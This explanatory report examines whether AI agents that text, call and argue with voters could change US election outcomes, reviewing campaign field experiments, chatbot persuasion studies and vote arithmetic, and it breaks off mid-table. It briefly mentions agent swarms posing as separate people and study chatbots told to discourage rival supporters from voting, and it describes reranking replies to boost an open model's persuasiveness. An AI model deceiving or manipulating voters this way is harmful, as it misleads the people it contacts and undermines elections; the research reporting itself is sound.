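# Would autonomous AI campaign operations move elections?

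## What AI campaign operations do, and what it takes to change a result

In an AI campaign operation, AI agents contact voters, write, raise funds or do research with little human direction of each step. An AI agent is a program built on a language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, that pursues a goal over many steps, such as holding a conversation or running a mailing. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a growing number of campaigns had such agents exchange text messages with voters. Researchers have also warned about agent swarms, in which many AI agents pose as separate people and coordinate toward one aim. Whether any of this could change who wins depends on how many votes it changes, but most of the evidence consists of reply rates, shifts on opinion scales and costs per conversation, which have to be converted into votes with some care.

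### What campaigns had the agents do

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for a House seat in heavily Republican West Virginia, had chatbots text voters for him, though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI." He told CBS News that he wanted people to feel that the campaign was listening. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agents can hold thousands of conversations a day, far more than a campaign's staff and volunteers could manage.

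Vendors work in much the same way. The campaign supplies approved material, such as the candidate's platform, voting record and past remarks, and the vendor builds an agent around it. A text goes out to a long list of phone numbers, and the agent answers whoever replies and records what they raise. Convos, a vendor whose clients included a group active in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, gives campaigns a detailed picture of voters' most common questions and frustrations, its co-founder told Deseret News (2026). Some campaigns also instruct the agent to change voters' minds.

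Accounts differ on whether a person or the AI sends the first text. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns in the use of AI, says in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person almost always writes and sends it, and the AI steps in when the recipient replies. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that Convos' agent sends the "starter texts" itself. Either way, the agent's discretion begins with the first reply, because sending one opening line to a whole list takes no judgement.

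Vendors limit that discretion in different ways. IONCandidate, which replies in the candidate's voice, passes sensitive or complex exchanges to human staff, according to Mitchell (2026), in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns*. Approved material narrows what an agent is likely to write but does not fully determine it. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that voters may receive false information, or promises that the campaign does not endorse.

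All this was still a minority practice. The American Association of Political Consultants' *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports a March survey of 213 of the association's members. Only 13% actively used AI tools that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and another 26% had experimented with them. Members most valued AI for drafting internal documents and summarising large amounts of text. In a similar survey of 68 campaign professionals in May, Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and politics, found that 59% used AI for drafting and 18% for chatbots or automated replies to voters. That 18% is about a dozen people, so it supports little more than the conclusion that some campaigns, but not most, used AI this way.

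### Degrees of autonomy

"AI in campaigns" covers everything from a speechwriter's chatbot to software that could run a voter-contact programme by itself. These uses differ in which decisions a person still makes.

| Degree | What the AI does | What a person still does | Standing in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting aid | Writes or summarises on request | Asks, edits and sends | Everyday use |
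| Staging agent | Carries out several steps and leaves a message ready to go | Approves the message | Early, partly still in development |
| Replying agent | Answers voters with no approval of each message | Chooses the list and the material, usually sends the first text | In use by a minority |
| Directing agent | Chooses whom to contact, when and with what | Sets the goal and the budget | A prospect only |

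Anchor Change gives an example of staging from the progressive side. After a doorstep conversation, the canvasser dictates a short memo. An agent transcribes it, labels the topics that came up, writes the voter a follow-up message that sounds like the candidate, and leaves it waiting in the texting tool. Developers were still building that workflow in the spring of 2026. Higher Ground Labs (2026) reports that a simpler system was already in use in the California primary, where one congressional campaign connected its database to Claude so that any staff member could ask questions about live field data in plain language. Higher Ground Labs invests in technology for Democratic campaigns, so it has a stake in that claim. When it published the post, it was still choosing which agentic campaign tools to fund.

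It is harder to tell whether campaigns use directing agents. In the Anchor Change survey, 22% of respondents used AI for voter targeting, but that may only mean that a model scored names and a person chose among them. Neither that survey nor NPR's reporting describes a campaign that let AI choose whom to contact.

Using AI to persuade voters by phone was also mostly a prospect. In April 2026 a Republican operative described agents that call voters and argue for a candidate, and Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* listed the idea as "on the horizon". Campaigns had already used AI callers. The Pennsylvania congressional candidate Shamaine Daniels used a conversational one in 2023, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (October 2025). A few months later, a synthetic volunteer called Jennifer phoned California primary voters for the House candidate Peter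 Dixon, according to Dawn's *AI bot ‘Jennifer’ calling California voters for Congress hopeful* (2024). Presumably the technology was available by 2026, but campaigns were not yet using it routinely.

Republican strategists were also polling simulated voters, AI agents that stand in for an area's electorate. These agents never contact anyone, so they could affect votes only through the decisions of people who read the poll results.

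### Labour and money

AI companies also take part in elections as donors, which news coverage easily confuses with the use of AI to run campaigns. Schneier on Security put the industry's reported spending against regulation at $100 million by October 2025, much of it aimed at influencing candidates before the midterms. This is ordinary political spending, and a television ad works the same way whether an AI company or a bank pays for it. An AI campaign operation reduces the labour cost of drafting, replying and research for whoever runs it, including candidates the industry opposes.

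The money can even lose votes for the candidates it supports. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), from an advocacy group hostile to the large technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races in which paid advertising carried a "tech accountability" message. One ad, in North Carolina's first district, attacked Laurie Buckhout for being backed by an AI super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. The vote calculation below covers only labour.

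### Receiving a message and accepting it

To be persuaded by a political message, a voter has to receive it and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take these two steps from a 1992 book by the political scientist John Zaller and argue that research on AI persuasion has mostly studied acceptance. Studies that pay people to talk to a chatbot ensure that participants receive the message. Outside such studies, reception is the larger obstacle. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for a conversation, 8,253 users saw the ad and 73 of them (under 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

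The two steps correspond roughly to two kinds of trial. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, usually for pay, and randomly assign some of them to see a message or have a conversation. They then compare those participants' answers with a control group's. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but everyone in the treated group receives the message. In a field experiment, a real campaign texts or visits a random part of its list and leaves the rest alone. Many of the people it tries to reach will have changed their number or will ignore the text.

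Field experimenters therefore often report an intent-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned to be contacted, including those who were never reached. People who answer a campaign's text probably differ from those who delete it. They may care more about politics, for example. If experimenters compared only the repliers with the control group, they would mistake those existing differences for an effect of the text. If a message does nothing to people who never receive it, the intent-to-treat effect is the share exposed multiplied by the effect on those exposed. For example, if only the 5% who reply are affected and the effect on them is four points, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.2 points.

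Estimates of how much of a survey-experiment effect would survive in the field are largely guesswork. Chen and colleagues asked twelve academics and campaign practitioners how much of a persuasive video's effect in their experiment would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was about 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%, which is wide enough to separate a serious threat from a negligible one.

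### Units of effect

Some studies report effects in percentage points. A rise in support from 50% to 51% is one point, or one more supporter in every hundred people. Others report movement along an answer scale, such as 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the movement by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary between people. If the standard deviation were 1.2 scale points, a shift of 0.36 points would be an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

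Only percentage points convert readily into votes, because a person who moves a whole scale point, from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", may still vote the same way.

The choice of measure also affects how durable persuasion looks. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants talked with a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges. Support for that policy rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still up about 5 points roughly a month later, so just under 40% of the effect remained. After the same conversations, the effect on an index averaging three related questions fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points, so about 57% remained. Neither measure concerns a vote for a candidate, which may be harder to shift than an opinion on tuition fees.

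### The vote calculation

Persuasion means changing which candidate or policy a person supports. The number of votes it changes is a product of five quantities:

> people targeted × share exposed × effect on those exposed × share of the effect left on election day × share who vote

A voter who switches from the rival changes the lead by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. A voter who would otherwise have abstained changes it by only one.

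In a hypothetical case, a campaign texts 200,000 people and 5% of them, 10,000, get into a conversation. The conversations raise support for the candidate by 4 points, which is 400 people. Half of the effect fades before election day, leaving 200 people, and 60% of those vote. The resulting 120 votes add 240 to the candidate's lead if they all came from the rival, or 120 if they all came from people who would otherwise have abstained. Because these quantities multiply, a low value for one reduces the total even when another is high. An agent twice as persuasive that reached half as many people would produce the same 120 votes.

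Multiplying an intent-to-treat effect by the share of people exposed counts exposure twice, because the effect already includes it. Some studies report the change in the gap between two candidates instead of the change in one candidate's support. Doubling that figure to account for switchers is also a mistake, because the gap already includes both the vote one candidate loses and the vote the other gains.

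Mobilisation means getting people who already agree to act, above all to vote, and its formula is shorter:

> people targeted × intent-to-treat turnout effect × (2s − 1)

Here s is the share of the additional voters who support the candidate. In a two-way race the rest support the rival, so each additional voter adds an average of s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1 votes to the candidate's margin. The formula needs no separate terms for exposure or fading, because the intent-to-treat effect includes people who were never reached and a turnout trial counts who actually voted.

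In another invented example, a campaign texts 200,000 people and raises turnout among them by half a percentage point, which brings out 1,000 additional voters. If 80% of them support the candidate, the candidate's lead grows by 600 votes. If 55% do, it grows by 100. At 50% the lead doesn't change, and below 50% it shrinks. The campaign also can't estimate s from its list alone, because the people who vote because of a reminder may lean differently from the list as a whole.

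The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, so the higher total for mobilisation is not evidence that it works better. Either calculation gives net votes, meaning the change in one candidate's lead over the rival. This changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by a smaller number. A gain of 240 net votes would reverse a 200-vote loss but not a 2,000-vote one. Any net votes the rival gains from its own operation must also be subtracted, though the two effects need not be equal, since Republican consultants have adopted AI faster than Democratic ones.

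## What field experiments found about ordinary campaign persuasion

Since the late 1990s, political scientists have worked with real campaigns to measure two of the quantities in the persuasion formula: a message's effect on the people who receive it, and how much of that effect lasts until election day. They studied canvassing and phone calls by humans, as well as mail and advertising. Their results may not hold for AI agents, but they show what campaigns have achieved so far.

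Kalla and Broockman (2017) assembled the largest collection of this evidence in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, which combines 40 earlier experiments with nine new studies of their own. They concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero.

### The forty earlier experiments

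Kalla and Broockman looked for every public study that compared a credible control group with voters a campaign had contacted. Most were randomised trials, and a few relied on natural experiments. The campaigns used mail, phone calls, doorstep visits, television, online ads and leaflets. Some researchers surveyed voters about whom they supported, and others used precinct returns. Where researchers asked only whether people liked or approved of a candidate, Kalla and Broockman used those answers instead.

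Each result is given as a change in the candidate's vote share and, where possible, as the effect on people the campaign actually reached. Converting these figures to votes therefore requires multiplying by the share of people reached.

Contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points. The data were reasonably compatible with effects between −0.29 and 0.55 points (the 95% confidence interval). Kalla and Broockman equate the average to about one persuaded voter in 800, and the most optimistic reading to one in 175. Experiments that randomised whole precincts and used actual election returns, which rules out misreporting by voters, found an average effect of −0.02 points.

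That interval is narrow mainly because of one mail experiment, which found an effect of 0.01 points. A meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise results, and this experiment received roughly 70% of the weight. The earlier evidence on conversations, the closest human counterpart to an AI agent that texts back, was much weaker. Eight studies of personal contact near an election found an average effect of −2 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 1.7 points.

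### The nine new studies

To fill that gap, Kalla and Broockman ran nine studies with Working America, the community affiliate of the AFL-CIO labour federation, during two elections in 2015 and the 2016 general election. Seven were randomised. The other two compared changes in opinion between voters whom canvassers had visited and voters they had not, a method that requires stronger assumptions.

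In the randomised studies, Working America first invited voters by mail to take a paid online survey. The survey asked dozens of political, social and cultural questions so that people would be less likely to connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then visited those who had responded. Every visit opened the same way, and once canvassers had found the right person, they continued with either the political script or a placebo. In the political version, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then compared the candidates' records on it. Later surveys went to the people canvassers had reached with either script. The comparison therefore excluded everyone who never came to the door and measured the conversation's effect on people who had it.

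The surveys asked about vote choice, how favourably people saw each candidate, and sometimes which candidate was better qualified. Kalla and Broockman combined the answers into one index, measured in standard deviations. In an evenly divided race, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no vote is 0.5, so they treated 0.02 standard deviations as one percentage point. Their results therefore partly measure how much people liked a candidate, which is presumably easier to change than their vote.

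The average effect in randomised experiments from the last two months of the 2016 campaign was −0.005 standard deviations (standard error 0.020), or about −0.25 percentage points, with a confidence interval of roughly −2.2 to 1.7. When Kalla and Broockman pooled new and old studies of personal contact near election day, the average effect was 0.58 points, with an interval of −0.50 to 1.66. The pooled data are consistent with no average effect, but also with one persuaded voter for every 60 conversations.

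Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation. The same organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 mayoral primary, and in 2016 it raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two points, more than canvassing usually does. The rival campaign can't have cancelled out the effect either, because a rival that doesn't know which voters are in the treatment group can't target them in response.

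### How early effects faded

Campaigns persuaded voters when they contacted them months before the election and researchers measured the effect immediately. Four studies in Kalla and Broockman's collection measured such an effect again later, and three of them also tested the same kind of contact close to the election. The figures below are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

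| Race and type of contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Governor, television ads | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| US Senate in Ohio, canvassing | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| State legislature special election, canvassing | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | Not tested |

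All of the immediate effects are statistically distinguishable from zero, but none of the later effects are. The television ads, which Rick Perry's campaign for governor ran many months before the election, lost their effect within a week. The Ohio canvassing took place in late August and early September, and its effect had disappeared by election day in November.

No single row proves that an effect disappeared. In the special election, for example, the later estimate is so imprecise that most of the original effect could have remained. The evidence for decay is that all four estimates dropped.

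Campaigns also can't avoid the problem by waiting to contact voters. Late contact had no detectable effect in any of the three races that allowed a comparison, though the difference between early and late contact was statistically significant only in Ohio. The hypothetical campaign in the previous section kept half of its effect until election day, which now looks optimistic for a general election.

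### Testing ads as they aired

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 survey experiments on 49 ads with 34,000 people throughout the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, they showed a fresh sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans either current campaign ads or an ad for car insurance, then asked participants whom they would vote for and how they rated the candidates. Because people answered right after being shown the ads, neither low exposure nor decay could shrink the measured effects.

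On average, an ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error just as large, so the true effect could be zero. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly.

The evidence on timing is mixed. In one analysis the effect on vote choice shrank by about 0.9 points a month as the election approached, which fits Kalla and Broockman's pattern. But when Coppock and colleagues showed the same ad in different weeks, it worked about equally well each time.

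The experiments also show how easily selective publication could make advertising look powerful or dangerous. The largest positive effect on ratings in any week was 0.43 scale points, a figure corrected in *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. If journals had published only the statistically significant weekly results, readers would have seen only that positive effect and three ads that backfired.

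Digital ads also had only a small effect outside a survey. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised field experiment with ads that appeared more than 1.1 million times, and estimated the effect on precinct-level Democratic vote share fairly precisely.

### Why the effects are small

Kalla and Broockman begin their explanation with party labels. Voters' opinions on issues now line up closely with their party, so few have a reason to vote for the other one. A canvasser who describes a candidate's positions usually gives people another reason to vote as they already would. Primaries and ballot measures lack these labels, and campaign contact clearly changes votes there.

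Voters have also heard most of the arguments by the autumn. A campaign can persuade people by giving them new information or by making them think harder about something they already know. By then, news coverage has usually supplied the information, and the other side is drawing attention to different issues. This would explain why the same canvass can work in August and fail in October. Nickerson and Rogers (*Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, 2020) argue that research overstates campaigns' influence when it tests one element apart from everything else voters encounter, or at a time when voters' party identities aren't fully active.

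Inattention means fewer voters see campaign messages, but it can't explain the canvassing results, because those voters had talked to someone face to face. Fatigue with canvassers doesn't explain them either, since the vast majority of those voters had received no other persuasive visit.

In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, Broockman and Kalla (2023) tested how much of voters' resistance to persuasion comes from party loyalty and how much from already knowing the candidates. They ran four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential race, with 113,742 people and 291 messages. If voters treat a message as evidence, it should move them less when they already have a lot of evidence about the candidate. If they stand by their party regardless, it should make little difference which candidate the message is about.

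The results favoured the first account. Messages about Joe Biden, whom voters knew less well, were much more persuasive than attacks on Donald Trump. Messages with more specific information also worked better, and some people crossed party lines after seeing them.

Broockman and Kalla found the same pattern in August 2024, when they tested 76 video ads on more than 100,000 people while advising Democratic consultants. Ads praising Kamala Harris won her support, but ads attacking Trump did not, they report in *What's better than calling Trump weird*. In a separate survey of swing-state voters, half did not know that Harris opposed cutting Social Security benefits.

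An AI agent with a candidate's full record may therefore have something useful to tell voters about a little-known candidate, but much less about a famous one. Broockman and Kalla questioned people immediately after they saw a message, so these experiments show which messages can persuade, but not how many of the votes gained would last until election day.

### Finding persuadable voters

Kalla and Broockman found a few effects close to a general election, all in campaigns that faced an unusual opponent and put great effort into finding the right voters. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position. Many did not know that the Republican senator was not consistently pro-choice. The group sent those voters a mailer about his position, which raised support for his opponent by 3.9 points, with an interval of 1.2 to 6.6. Few campaigns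 could copy this, because the senator was out of step with many of his own voters on an issue they cared about, and the method works only for people who answer surveys.

In 2016, Working America used experiments to find voters it could persuade. It canvassed a random part of its list, surveyed voters afterwards to see which groups had moved, and then concentrated on the responsive groups. In North Carolina, canvassers left a flyer attacking the Republican governor over a law on transgender people's use of bathrooms. Black voters appeared to move towards the Democrat and white voters away, so the organisation dropped many white voters from its list. It had not expected that split, and an average across all voters would have hidden it.

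In their own brief, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, Kalla and Broockman report that this targeting gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition in the presidential race in one state. They report a gain of 9.3 in a Senate race in another state. Writing for Good Authority, a political science site, they estimated that the new targeting produced many thousands of votes that would have cost millions of dollars to win by other means.

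The first figure probably counts net votes already. Kalla and Broockman's estimate for the presidential race in Ohio after retargeting was 2.75 points of vote share, with an interval of 0.30 to 5.20. Doubling that to include the vote the rival loses gives 5.5 net votes per 100 conversations. The 9.3 is harder to reconcile with their detailed results. The two Senate estimates after retargeting were 2.5 and −0.8 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

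All of these estimates come from the non-randomised comparisons, and Kalla and Broockman warn that the exceptions could be flukes. They also served as unpaid consultants to Working America. Still, if the estimate of 5.6 is right, 10,000 conversations would produce 560 net votes, more than twice the 240 in the previous section's example. That makes targeting the most promising result here for anyone who can hold conversations cheaply. But the method needs a large number of conversations and then enough survey answers to learn which voters were persuaded, and an AI agent supplies only the conversations.

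### Field evidence from 2025

*Persuasion and Persistence* (Nickerson, 2025) reports an experiment from Barack Obama's 2012 campaign that suggests persuasion can last longer than the television results imply. That January and February, volunteers called about 345,000 numbers in 19 states and completed nearly 55,000 calls. Surveys a few days later found that a completed call had raised Obama's share against Mitt Romney by about 5 points among people with a preference.

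About 80% of that effect remained six to ten weeks after the calls. A survey at twelve weeks, still months before the election, found no evidence of any effect.

The result is consistent with no votes gained in November, but it shows that one scripted conversation can shift opinion of a sitting president for well over a month. Only 16% of attempts ended in a completed call, so if the people surveyed were typical, the immediate effect on everyone the volunteers tried to reach was about 0.8 points. They may not have been typical, since only about 9% of those called for the survey responded, and the respondents' average age was 60.

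Stronger evidence against the view that campaign persuasion generally has no effect comes from the 2024 campaign. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. The most effective encouragement was a set of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political content, each worth up to $20. People offered the quizzes watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

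Shortly before the election, their policy views had moved about 0.1 standard deviations to the left relative to the views of people assigned to follow non-political creators. Those following mainly political creators also became several percentage points more likely to report voting for Harris. Chmel and colleagues judge these effects larger than those of typical campaign outreach. They found them during a presidential campaign, when Kalla and Broockman's results suggest persuasion should fail.

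Part of the gap arose because the people following non-political creators moved to the right. The vote measure is also self-reported, and the effect on views of the parties and candidates had weakened by January. The researchers detected no effect on turnout. Still, the experiment suggests that months of contact with someone they come to trust can persuade people in a way that a single visit or ad cannot. But that contact amounted to 55 to 75 videos per person, 11 to 15 from each of five creators, and the researchers had to pay people to watch that many. A campaign's text conversation is closer to one of Obama's phone calls than to months of videos.

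In another field trial from the same election, messages meant to build trust in elections raised neither general confidence nor turnout among conservative voters in Texas, although similar messages had produced large effects in survey experiments. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports the results, which Thad Kousser and colleagues analysed.

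### Small effects in a close race

An effect can be too small for most experiments to detect and still decide an election. Coppock made this argument in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) about his own results, which he said "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election." However, his team could distinguish only the effect on candidates' ratings from zero, and their estimate of the effect on votes was less certain.

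The same arithmetic applies to Kalla and Broockman's average. Suppose a campaign reaches 100,000 people shortly before an election and all of them vote. An effect of 0.13 points would change 130 votes, or 260 net votes if those voters switch from the rival. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 580 net votes to a gain of 1,100. A gain of 260 or 1,100 would reverse a 200-vote defeat, but a loss of 580 would widen it, and existing experiments can't rule out that loss.

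Some ads may change vote choice by much more than the 0.7-point average. Coppock and colleagues estimated that effects varied between experiments with a standard deviation of 2 points, although chance alone could plausibly explain the variation. If the variation is real, a campaign that could identify its best ads in advance would do noticeably better than average, at least immediately after people watched them.

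Most field experiments test one additional contact, and Kalla and Broockman accept that many effects too small to detect might add up over a whole campaign. One pollster compared such experiments to giving someone a single potato chip and then checking their health. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested much heavier exposure. During the 2020 presidential race, a left-leaning organisation spent $8.9 million over eight months on digital ads against Trump and for Biden in five battleground states. The experiment covered 2 million voters, and those in the treatment group received an average of 754 ad impressions.

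The ads had no detectable effect on overall turnout. They raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, and the difference between these effects was barely distinguishable from zero. Some Trump leaners may have stayed at home because the ads changed their opinion of him, or they may just have lost enthusiasm. Aggarwal and colleagues had records of whether people voted but not whom they chose, so they could not tell which explanation was right or how many people a sustained campaign persuades to switch sides.

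## How far one conversation with an AI changes a voter's mind

Canvassers, mail and advertising have rarely changed many votes shortly before a general election. Chatbots move opinions much further in survey experiments, at least for a while. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, came closest to testing real votes. They had chatbots argue for candidates around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and for and against a ballot measure in Massachusetts.

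### Three national elections and a ballot measure

In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris (0) and Donald Trump (100). They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot, which took about eight minutes, and rated the candidates again. Chance decided which candidate the chatbot supported. It had instructions to be respectful and factual, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*

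Each figure below is the difference between people who talked with one candidate's chatbot and people who talked with the rival's.

| Election | Participants | Candidate preference (0–100 scale) | Stated vote (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

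Some people in the Canadian and Polish samples talked with altered versions of the chatbot, such as one that avoided facts. The effects are for the 766 Canadians and 523 Poles who used the standard version.

Everyone in these three experiments talked to a chatbot that supported one side or the other, so the differences between the groups combine the effects of two opposing chatbots. A single chatbot had about half as much effect. In Canada, people moved about 5 points towards the candidate their chatbot supported. In the US, the pro-Harris chatbot raised her stated vote by 2.1 percentage points compared with what the same people had said beforehand, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his by 1.4.

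The average ad in the experiments by Coppock and colleagues moved vote choice by 0.7 points, so a conversation was two to three times as effective at changing stated vote. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) puts the effect at roughly four times that of television ads. That multiple is based on a narrower result, reported in 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*, that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points along the preference scale. People who already support a candidate have less room to move toward that candidate, so the average across everyone is lower.

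The American chatbots also had instructions to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage the rival's supporters from voting. Among their own candidate's supporters, the stated likelihood of voting rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, but neither chatbot detectably lowered it among the rival's supporters.

The Massachusetts experiment tested views on a ballot question to legalise some psychedelic drugs. It was smaller, with about 500 people, but its effects were much larger. Among the 193 people without strong views, those who heard the case for yes ended up 22.7 points closer to yes on a 100-point scale than those who heard the case for no. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards yes compared with a control group, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points towards no.

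Broockman and Kalla found that messages work better on less familiar subjects. That roughly fits these results, in which people's views moved most on the ballot question and least on the American presidential race. But the experiments also differed in country, date and participants, so they can't show that familiarity caused the differences.

### What "one in 25" counts

News reports described the same results as the share of people who changed sides. Myers and Rosenbluth give one in 25 for the US and roughly one in 10 for Canada and Poland. Readers could easily take these as shares of everyone who talked with a chatbot and think the effect was about twice as large as it was.

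*Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that one in 35 Americans who had said they would not vote for Trump switched to him after talking with a chatbot that supported him. The equivalent figure for Harris was one in 21. The two rates average about one in 26.

The vote shifts that Lin and colleagues report fit this reading. About half of the American participants were not planning to vote for Harris, and one in 21 of them is 2.4% of everyone who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot. The share who said they would vote for her rose by 2.1 points, and a few people switching away from her would explain the difference. In Canada, about half were not planning to vote for Mark Carney, and one in 10 of them is 5% of the whole group. The share who said they would vote for him rose by 5.0 points.

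For a campaign in an American presidential race, the right starting figure is roughly one in 25 if it contacts only people who lean towards the rival, and closer to one in 50 if it contacts everyone.

### How much lasted a month

Lin and colleagues surveyed the American participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. About a third of the effect reportedly remained.

That third comes from comparing how much each person's view changed straight after the conversation with how much of that change remained at the follow-up. On average, people kept 0.34 of a point for every point they had first moved. The figures for stated vote were higher, at 0.50 for Harris and 0.63 for Trump. If everyone who didn't respond to the follow-up had returned to their original view, the 0.34 would fall to 0.25.

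A more ordinary test compares the two groups at the follow-up. The difference between them in candidate preference had shrunk to about 26% of its original size and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely than the other group to choose Harris (interval 0.4 to 5.5), but the share choosing Trump was essentially the same in both groups.

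Lin and colleagues argue that the group comparison has too little statistical power to detect an effect that has shrunk, and their simulations support this. But the person-by-person method also counts changes that had nothing to do with the chatbot's arguments. Someone who reconsidered the race because a survey asked about it might have changed their view lastingly whichever side the chatbot took. A third is a reasonable working estimate of how much of the effect lasts, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the immediate effect.

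### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested far more variations, but on policies rather than candidates. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated how much they agreed with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers report changes in these ratings as percentage points, meaning points on the scale, not the share of people who changed sides.

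The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message when GPT-4o wrote both, and 52% more persuasive when GPT-4.5 did. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month, close to the estimate from the American election experiment.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

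The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked one. This added 2.3 points on average for open models, which anyone can download and modify. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it raised the effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government would therefore not need a leading company's best model or its permission.

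The instructions given to chatbots also affected how persuasive they were. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6, the best result of eight strategies. Chatbots told to appeal to the listener's moral values or to use deep canvassing did worse than those given no strategy. Deep canvassing is a technique in which human canvassers ask about people's own experiences and listen without judgement.

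### Differences between models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared newer models with each other and with a real alternative, the short campaign video, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Their two experiments, in August and November 2025, tested 19,145 Americans on a $15 minimum wage and lower in-state tuition fees for undocumented immigrants. They report the share of people on the chatbot's side, so a difference of one percentage point represents one person in 100.

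On tuition fees, chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and a video raised it by 13.5. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, using an older Claude model, found no clear difference between chatbots and videos. On the minimum wage, chatbots raised support by 13.6 points and the video by 5.9. The video figure comes from the earlier experiment, with an adjustment for differences between the samples, because a technical fault blanked the video in the newer one.

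In November the chatbots argued against whatever view the participant held. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved a net 16.7% of people to its side, GPT-5 14.5%, Gemini 3 13.6% and Grok 4 10.7%. The ranking on tuition fees was the same, though much less certain. Developers have since released stronger models, so the ranking may not last. The gap between the best and worst models still matters, because a campaign can choose its model far more easily than it can recruit better canvassers.

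Chen, Kalla and Le also gave some chatbots the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in Britain. The instructions made no difference overall. They made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

### Chatbots against skilled people

None of this shows whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a good human persuader, which matters to a campaign deciding whether to replace its volunteers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. British participants rated one of ten policy statements from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with either a person or an AI, without being told which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

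| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
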